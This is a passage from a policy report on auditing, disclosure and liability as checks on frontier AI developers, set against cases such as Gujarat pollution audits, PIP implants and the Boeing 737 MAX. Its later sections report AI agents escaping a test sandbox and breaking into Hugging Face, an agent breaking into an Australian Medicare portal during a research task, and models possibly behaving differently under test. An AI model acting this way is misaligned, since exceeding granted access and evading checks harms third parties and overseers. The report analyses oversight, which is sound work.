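Nobody repeated these audits to find out how many violations the factories really had. A factory that pays for its own audit may have fewer violations because it is better run, and a returning auditor may find fewer because the factory has fixed those from the last visit. Short and colleagues adjusted for many differences between factories, but the Gujarat backchecks are much stronger evidence because they measured the plants' pollution directly.

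The finding about returning auditors also conflicts with an auditor's need to know a client well. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a company's books. A regulator could still choose the auditor and set the end date in advance, so the auditor could not earn a renewal by being lenient.

### Breast implants with a valid certificate

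European law lets manufacturers of many products declare for themselves that their products meet safety standards. Brundage and colleagues explain that for riskier products, an accredited private company called a notified body must review the design and carry out tests. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German firm, to certify its silicone breast implants. PIP's documents specified medical-grade silicone, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. French officials discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

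TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case brought by a German patient. It announced every visit in advance, never examined PIP's business records and never had the implants inspected. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine such records, but it had to act if it had evidence that a product might break the rules.

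TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it. If so, the auditor reported its findings honestly, and a higher penalty for auditors who lie would not have helped. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and the documents describing the implant, and PIP could pass those checks while selling a different implant. Testing a few implants bought from a hospital could have exposed the difference.

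The EU now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of the riskier kinds of device unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. That is a sensible response to PIP's fraud, but we cannot tell from one case how often certifiers missed similar frauds or how many the new rules prevent.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The manufacturer pays their salaries even though they represent the FAA in this role.

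Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, the pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the crashes.

Brundage and colleagues report that by then the FAA had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys they cite, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA said they felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected.

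These employees had more to lose than an outside auditor, because a Boeing engineer who angered management risked a whole career, while an audit firm with 50 clients can survive losing one. V was therefore very large for each of them in the calculation. The FAA could withdraw their authorisation, but that threat was weak if officials rarely looked closely at the work.

Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled FAA officials about the software. Even if officials had examined more of the aircraft themselves, they would still have depended on Boeing for much of their information. Commercial flying in rich countries had also become extremely safe over decades in which the FAA delegated work.

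The 96% figure is less informative than it seems, because most parts of an aircraft cannot make it crash. It matters much more whether officials certified the few dangerous systems themselves and understood them. In 2020 Congress limited manufacturers' power to certify safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. The stronger protection should make honesty less risky for engineers who still depend on Boeing for their salary.

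### Which features make audits informative

Similar conditions recur across these cases, but the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The company neither chooses nor pays its auditor | Part of the successful package in Gujarat; auditors reported fewer violations when factories paid | Strong as part of a package, moderate alone |
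| Someone repeats part of the audit without warning | Part of the Gujarat package; American audit teams worked harder on audits they expected someone to check | Strong as part of a package, moderate alone |
| Auditors gain from accuracy or lose from errors | Reports in Gujarat changed when accuracy pay began; American auditors changed after criticism | Moderate |
| An official body inspects the auditors | Two careful American comparisons, neither of them random | Moderate for better reports, weak for less harm |
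| Auditors have enough training and experience | Results from factory audits and from new American audit firms | Moderate to weak |
| The audit covers the product or activity itself | PIP's certificates | One case |
| Employees can report problems without risking their careers | Surveys at Boeing | One case |
| A regulator punishes what the audit reveals | In Gujarat, the plants that faced the harshest penalties improved most | Moderate |

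Only the Gujarat experiment measured an audit reform's effects on both the auditors' reports and the harm itself. The American studies show that oversight can improve reports even when companies keep paying their auditors, which makes it useful to a government that cannot change who pays. However, they provide little evidence on whether companies caused less damage as a result.

Audits were also easier to check in Gujarat than in many industries, because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant and an engineer with standard equipment could repeat an auditor's measurement within days. If a second auditor disagrees with the first about whether a company's safety precautions are adequate, the first may have lied or made a mistake, or the two may only differ in judgement. American auditors already say that inspectors' criticisms of their work are differences of judgement. The less precisely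 a law defines what the auditor must measure, the harder it is to prove that a report was false, so q falls even if the regulator repeats every audit.

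## What an audit of an AI developer can establish

Without numerical limits like those for pollution in Gujarat, what a clean report on an AI developer means depends on what the auditor set out to check. The auditor may have checked whether the developer followed its own safety framework, whether the framework is adequate, or whether the model is safe.

Suppose Tolland, an AI developer, promises in its framework to give every new model 200 hacking exercises before release and to add stronger safeguards if the model solves more than half of them. The latest model solves 90, so Tolland releases it with the usual safeguards. An auditor reads the test records and correctly reports that Tolland kept its promise.

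But Tolland allowed the model only an hour for each exercise, while a criminal can let it work for days. Given three days for each, the model would have solved 150. The framework is inadequate because its test badly understates the ability it is supposed to measure. The model is also unsafe, because criminals can use it to break into hospital networks despite the usual safeguards. The auditor missed both problems without making a mistake, because its job was only to check whether Tolland kept its promises.

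A developer can break its framework without endangering anyone, for example by skipping a promised test of a harmless model. It can also follow a sensible framework and still release a dangerous model, because the model has a flaw that nobody knew to look for.

Compliance is easier to check than the adequacy of a framework or the safety of a model, since the auditor mainly needs the developer's promise and honest records. To judge whether a framework is adequate, the auditor must decide which risks matter and how much testing is enough, and experts disagree about both. Nobody can prove that a model is safe, because its safety depends on what millions of users and attackers will do with it. An auditor can only find some of the dangers and estimate how likely others are.

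### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information, but *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that neither had a comparable audit duty.

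The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning, and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each of these companies must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law's main safety duties, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

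One of those duties is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, theft of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set a minimum standard for any of them. Tolland's framework could describe its one-hour hacking exercises and satisfy the law, so the audit mostly checks compliance, not whether the framework is adequate.

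The auditor does have some room to go further. The report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to prevent more;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The assessment of internal controls could reveal bad management at a company that has not yet broken a promise. A framework must also describe how the developer incorporates recognised standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If Tolland's competitors all gave their models several days for each hacking exercise, an auditor could ask why Tolland allowed one hour.

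#### What the auditor and the state can see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The law does not mention staff interviews or the auditor's own tests of the model. An auditor could probably get the logs of a test network as "materials", but might need the developer's agreement to question the engineer who set it up.

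Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask to see the report, the developer can still black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version. Officials might therefore learn that Tolland's test network had a serious weakness without learning what it was, which would make it hard to tell whether Tolland had fixed it.

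#### Penalties and vague promises

A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that must be audited and negligible for the largest, so these companies may worry more about bad publicity.

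Penalising a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. If Tolland promises that no model will have an internet connection during a hacking exercise, an auditor who finds one has found a violation, but the auditor could hardly ever prove a violation of a promise to isolate models "as appropriate". The law requires developers to publish their frameworks and to justify any material change within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a promise because critics can see the change. It does not stop a company from writing a vague framework in the first place.

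A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI supported a narrower one. Such evaluations would come closer to checking whether a model is safe. But a fixed schedule could miss a model that its developer replaces between evaluations, so it would be better to require an evaluation of each important release.

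### Registered auditors in California

Illinois requires audits but has no official body that approves or inspects the auditors. The two laws that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one.

The stricter of the two is AB 1405. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text. Auditors may not:

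- have a financial or other interest that would be likely to impair their independence;
- audit a system or process they helped to design or run;
- assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months;
- look for a job at the company while auditing it.

An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company. The final version lets them start negotiating as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for a job at Tolland still has a reason to write a friendly report, even though it is illegal to discuss the job before the audit ends. This gap is significant because most people qualified to do these audits could also work for a developer.

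One useful rule requires the auditor to list anything within the audit's scope that nobody assessed, and any important gaps in access. A reader of the report could then see that Tolland had refused to hand over its network logs. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

Registration does not prove that an auditor is skilled. An applicant provides contact details, a description of its services, any accreditations and an account of its methods. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules instead, although knowing how to audit accounts does not qualify them to judge a test for biological weapons.

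#### Voluntary verifiers

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. The state will designate them using published criteria for technical expertise, methods and independence, and can suspend or remove them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer does not have to use one, and can pay the one it chooses at reasonable market rates.

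Early drafts of California's SB 813 offered developers legal protection if they volunteered to have a model certified. The April 2025 version would have given them immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have told courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, a court can consider that a developer was audited under a standard the state has identified, but the audit does not decide the case.

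The weaker reward for certification is probably safer than immunity. If a certificate gave Tolland immunity, Tolland would want the most lenient verifier it could find, and the victims of a bad model would bear the harm from the verifier's mistakes. But the weaker reward also gives developers less reason to volunteer for a demanding audit.

Lawmakers also dropped a distinction between compliance and adequacy. The California State Assembly's *SB 813*, a committee analysis of an earlier draft, distinguished an audit of compliance with state law from an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final text defines an audit only by the controls and processes needed to comply with state law. Verifiers must still have expertise in assessing risk, so they can offer developers more than an audit as the law defines it.

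#### The plan for verifiers inside the laboratories

Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mention AI agents that had worked to defeat developers' security protocols. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the order requires the state to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the auditors' register by 1 December 2027.

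It also gave officials until 16 November to recommend whether the law should go further, with the help of outside experts. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists the proposals. Frontier developers might have to:

- keep a designated verifier on site to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- have their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified against standards that a verification organisation considers adequate;
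- build an emergency shutoff whose effectiveness a verifier would test continually;
- report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The second proposal could let an audit assess whether a developer's framework is adequate, if the verifiers' standards cover what a framework must achieve and not just whether the paperwork is accurate. On-site verifiers would resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised, but developers would have a legal duty to accept them. The verifiers would have none of an official inspector's powers, such as ordering an experiment to stop, unless the legislature added those powers.

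Two days after the deadline, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight". The executive order does not require developers to accept a verifier or install a shutoff, and the proposals it listed would need changes to state law.

### How the new rules compare with Gujarat

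The Gujarat reform made auditors far more truthful by changing who chose them, who paid them, who checked their readings and how much they earned for accuracy. The table compares the state laws with the reform on these four points.

| Feature | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns the auditor | No | No |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | No, the company pays, but the fee cannot depend on the result | No, the company pays, but a verifier's fee cannot depend on the result |
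| Someone repeats part of the audit without warning | Not required | Not required, though officials can investigate complaints |
| Auditors gain from accuracy or lose from errors | No specific reward or penalty | Possible loss of registration or designation, and referral to the attorney general |

Both states ban audit fees that depend on a good result. But an auditor paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please the client if it wants to be hired again next year. This matters more in AI than in most industries because there are so few clients. An audit firm that works for two frontier developers loses half of this business if one of them leaves. Neither state limits how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

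A better system would also be easy to run because there are few developers. If ten companies needed an audit, a state could draw their auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms, collect the fees itself and pay a second team to repeat part of two or three audits each year. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. The main obstacle is probably the shortage of qualified auditors, since a lottery among three firms doesn't achieve much if two of them have ties to the developer.

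Backchecks work best on facts. A second team could easily confirm whether Tolland ran 200 exercises and how many the model solved, but not whether its managers are sufficiently independent. A state that wants honest audits should therefore have them cover as many independently checkable facts as possible.

#### The auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reports to directors can tell them what managers would rather withhold, which could help even if the public never sees the report.

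The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that replaced a critical auditor with a friendlier one would not break any law. The accord also does not substitute for the audit in Illinois. The state lets a developer follow a federal regime instead of its own only if the federal regime requires equivalent independent audits.

### Four levels of assurance

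Brundage and colleagues proposed a much more demanding audit in January 2026. It would examine both whether a company keeps its promises and whether its practices are adequate. It would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who studied only the released model would miss a careless security team that leaves the model's weights open to theft, or engineers who use a more dangerous, unreleased model inside the company.

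Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can see and conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly judges a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
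| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the lowest level, an auditor might test a copy of the model supplied by Tolland, with no independent way to confirm that customers use the same model. The implant maker PIP exploited a similar gap by selling implants that differed from the ones described in its documents. At the highest level, the auditor could detect such a switch. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels can't be reached with current technology and organisation, and want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research and early trials.

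An auditor needs more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of management decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could also summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly, provided the auditor can check the summaries.

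The Illinois audit does not match any one level on this scale. It covers the company's management, as the second level would, but the auditor could meet the law's requirements mainly by reading documents, without testing the model. Two auditors could therefore both certify that a developer had "substantially complied" after doing very different amounts of work. The law requires them to describe their methods, so a careful reader could notice the difference, but a stated assurance level would make it obvious to other readers too.

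#### Lessons from other industries

Brundage and colleagues base many of their proposals on older kinds of auditing. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and security experts who try to break into their systems. Deep access is therefore possible in principle, although the theft of a frontier model's weights could do far more damage than leaked accounts.

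They want a non-profit body, modelled on the American board that inspects company auditors, to accredit AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to choose a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The accounting studies and the Gujarat experiment support these ideas fairly well, but nobody has yet tested them on AI developers.

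Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and could gain from a law requiring companies to buy more audits. They are also among the few people who have examined frontier models from outside a developer. Their judgement that the higher levels are not yet feasible is more convincing because it limits what they can offer.

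### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Audits of frontier AI developers are too new to have results, but two earlier laws have made companies pay for audits of their algorithms. New York City began enforcing one of them in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job applicants to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tools.

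The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though the employer might face a lawsuit under other laws against discrimination.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its managers rely on their own judgement enough to escape the rule.

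The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and received only two in about two years. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This suggests that the low number of known violations was due more to how the department looked for them than to how employers behaved.

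Illinois has largely avoided the problem of coverage. Coverage there depends on computing power and revenue, which are much easier to establish than how much a manager relied on a score. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statements it requires, and there are so few large developers that an official would notice a missing audit. But Illinois, too, requires an audit without setting a minimum standard that the developer's safeguards have to meet.

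### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The companies published most of the first reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms carried out many of the audits.

These audits are closer to what Brundage and colleagues propose than the Illinois audit is. Auditors have a right to enter premises, see all relevant data and ask questions. They give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, they must recommend changes, and the platform then has a month to report how it will make them or why it refuses. The reports go to the European Commission, which can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

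The law also requires platforms to do more than keep their own promises. They must assess serious risks to society, such as harm to children or elections, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. The auditor must judge whether they have. But there is no agreed way to measure how much a recommendation algorithm harms children, and no agreement on how much harm is acceptable. The EU's detailed audit rules require a platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, but they don't provide a common set. An auditor who mostly accepts the platform's benchmarks is doing little more than checking whether it kept its own promises.

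The platform also chooses the auditor. The law bars fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years and restricts the other services it can sell to the platform. But an auditor that can earn fees from one of the world's largest companies for ten years still has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the law. The violations concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Officials had opened the investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits cannot have prompted it. The case shows that the regulator could find and punish violations without the audits. The audits may still be useful, since an auditor's recommendations may lead a platform to fix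 problems before officials get involved.

Neither regime has measured harm in a way comparable to the pollution survey in Gujarat. New York's experience is reasonable evidence that audits achieve little when companies decide whether the duty applies to them and officials hardly check. We can learn more from the European experience about how to organise an audit than about whether it makes anyone safer.

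### What an honest auditor can miss

Auditors can miss problems even when they are honest, skilled and independent. The most obvious cause is restricted access. If Tolland forbids an auditor to copy its logs, the auditor cannot run them through software that might reveal an unusual connection, and has to look for it by eye.

An auditor with full access may still miss problems if it checks only a sample. Suppose Tolland ran 5,000 tests last year, and in ten of them the model had an open connection to the internet. An auditor who examines 100 of the tests at random has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Examining 1,000 raises the chance to about 89%. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records were very rare, so an auditor with a small sample would very likely have missed them.

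Auditors can check for outgoing traffic fairly well, because software can search every log for it and they can test the network itself. The law would have to give them the right to do both. Searching logs works less well when the company never recorded the relevant information, or when nobody knows what a dangerous event would look like in the logs.

Test results also go out of date. If an auditor approves Tolland's model in March and Tolland connects it to new tools in April, users choosing the model in May may still rely on the March report. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit list the assumptions behind its findings, and that a finding be automatically marked as out of date when one of its assumptions no longer holds. The report on Tolland could state that its conclusions apply only while the model has no access to those tools, but someone would still have to tell users when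 that changes.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind would not show whether it does.

An auditor can put less weight on the model's good behaviour and more on precautions that would limit the damage if it behaved badly, such as a closed test network, a tested way to shut the model down and staff who watch the alarms. These precautions are also easier for a second team to check. An auditor can also find some serious faults, such as Anthropic's open internet connections, regardless of how the models tend to behave.

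## Disclosure, liability and insurance as checks on AI developers

In the bank studies, countries that made banks inform private investors tended to have more lending and fewer bad loans. For example, a bondholder who reads in a bank's accounts that bad loans are rising might sell her bonds or demand a higher interest rate, because she will lose money if the bank fails. The bank then has a reason to lend more carefully.

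Private monitoring of this kind has four steps:

- information: accurate facts about the firm reach outsiders;
- understanding: they can tell what the facts mean;
- stake: they lose something if the firm is unsafe;
- influence: they can make the firm change.

The table is a rough assessment of who could do this for an AI developer. It includes employees, who are insiders but can act independently of managers.

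| | Information | Understanding | Stake in harm to strangers | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Published reports, and whatever managers tell large shareholders | Uneven | Up to the amount they invested | Strong for large shareholders |
| Business customers | Published reports and their own tests of the product | Good for their own uses | Small | They can change supplier |
| Insurers | Whatever they demand before selling a policy | Limited by a lack of past accidents | Up to the policy's limit, minus its exclusions | They can charge more or refuse cover |
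| Employees | Good, at least about their own team | Good | The same as anyone else's, but many own shares that gain from fast growth | They can object, resign or go to officials |
| Outside researchers | What the developer lets them see | Good | Little or no money | Mostly publicity |

A bank's bondholders earn fixed interest, so they gain nothing when a bigger risk succeeds. Most of the money behind a young AI company comes from shareholders, who gain a great deal if it releases a powerful model before its competitors, so they may want it to take more risk than a lender would. Some AI companies also borrow, but their lenders worry mainly about whether the company will earn enough to repay them.

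Business customers have the clearest interest in a product that works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that harm a firm's customers from those that harm outsiders. If a coding model keeps introducing bugs, customers will pay less for it or leave, so the developer has a reason to fix it even without a lawsuit. Tam advises customers to protect themselves by checking their contracts with developers for safety and reporting duties, restricting what AI systems may do, and keeping a way to switch them off.

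None of this helps a company that never bought the product. One of Trout's examples of harm to outsiders is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's customers could keep using its products, so they had little financial reason to ask how it isolated its test networks.

### When the loss is larger than the firm

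A court can give a developer a reason to protect strangers by making it pay for the harm it causes. Victims first have to trace the harm to the developer and usually show that the developer was careless. That is difficult when agents from two companies interact and cause damage that neither company's agents would have caused alone.

Even a perfect court cannot collect more than a developer has. A firm worth $1 trillion that causes $5 trillion of harm can pay for at most a fifth of it. It would probably pay much less, because its value consists largely of expected profits, and the disaster would destroy many of those. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully.

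Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of this $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows what the precaution is worth to different parties, generously assuming that the firm could pay out its full value. The insurer has sold a policy with a $20 billion limit, Trout's estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company.

| | Largest possible loss | Yearly value of the precaution |
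|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $5 trillion | $25 billion |
| The developer's shareholders | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| The insurer | $20 billion | $100 million |

If the precaution costs $10 billion a year, society should want it, but the shareholders would lose money on it. If it costs $1 billion, the shareholders should want it too, as long as their managers estimate the risk correctly. Trout doubts they will, because founders of young companies tend to be overconfident and people tend to neglect disasters they have never seen.

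Limited assets can also make a firm more careful. A firm that expects to go bankrupt after an accident may spend freely on precautions, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. Trout notes that this effect matters less for rarer accidents, so it offers little protection against catastrophes.

Industries with smaller firms provide good evidence of the basic problem. Trout cites a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower of oil and gas producers in Texas. After the state began to require financial cover for environmental damage, small producers caused less damage and produced less, while larger firms made up most of the lost production. But the largest AI developers can pay for an ordinary accident themselves, and no insurer could cover a $5 trillion one. Trout therefore expects insurance to correct the problem at small developers but to do little about it at the largest.

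### What California and New York make developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly address the information step. Both laws use the same training compute and revenue thresholds as the Illinois law, and put most of the duties on developers that exceed both thresholds. The table compares the main duties, based on National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) for California and the guide *New York RAISE Act* for New York.

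| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the developer | A safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially changed model | The same |
| Sent to the state | Summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every quarter | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
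| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Required for large developers, with renewal at least every two years |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Victims in either state cannot sue a developer for breaking these rules, though they can still sue on other grounds. California lets some employees sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger.

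New York has gone further by creating an office that can interpret what developers send. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT, which must publish a yearly report on frontier safety, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will test models and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers. This could provide some of the understanding that investors and customers lack.

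Neither law tells developers how safe they have to be. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill set no standards for the disclosures. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* treats this as an advantage, because developers can experiment and legislators can base later rules on risks that have appeared. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and co-authors (2026), likewise describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, but calls for fuller incident reports and a stronger system for verifying companies' claims. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

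#### The first year of SB 53

The case for a narrow law depends on it producing useful evidence, and the attack on Hugging Face was an early test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California office that receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The duty to report mostly covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

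New York's shorter deadline would probably not have helped. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes a similar definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Many near misses fall far below that threshold, but outsiders would need to know about them to judge whether a larger accident is likely.

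Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027. These may help legislators see which kinds of accident are common, but they won't show insurers which developer to charge more or customers which developer to leave.

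The state has used other means against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September, and it replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In mid-November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The lawsuit may reach conduct that the reporting duty missed, because a company can mislead the public even when it owes the state no incident report. However, the allegation is unproven, and the suit came four months after the attack.

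### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about another break-in shows further limits of voluntary disclosure. In an internal test, the company had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of e-mails and messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

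| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, notice the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
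| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). But anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it until the portal went offline, and OpenAI had a record of the breach for at least 34 days before then. The company said it had needed time for "validating and investigating the facts" before notifying Australia, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

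If a deadline like New York's had covered this kind of breach and run from 12 August, the e-mail would have been sent 26 days earlier. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been sent two weeks earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI apparently discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs.

The e-mail was also not properly understood at first. Services Australia initially rated the incident as low impact, and the AI Safety Institute, which had the relevant expertise, heard about it nine days after the e-mail arrived. A report under SB 53 would have gone to California and might not have reached the Australian government any sooner. Australia's proposed regulator could give developers an obvious place to send such reports.

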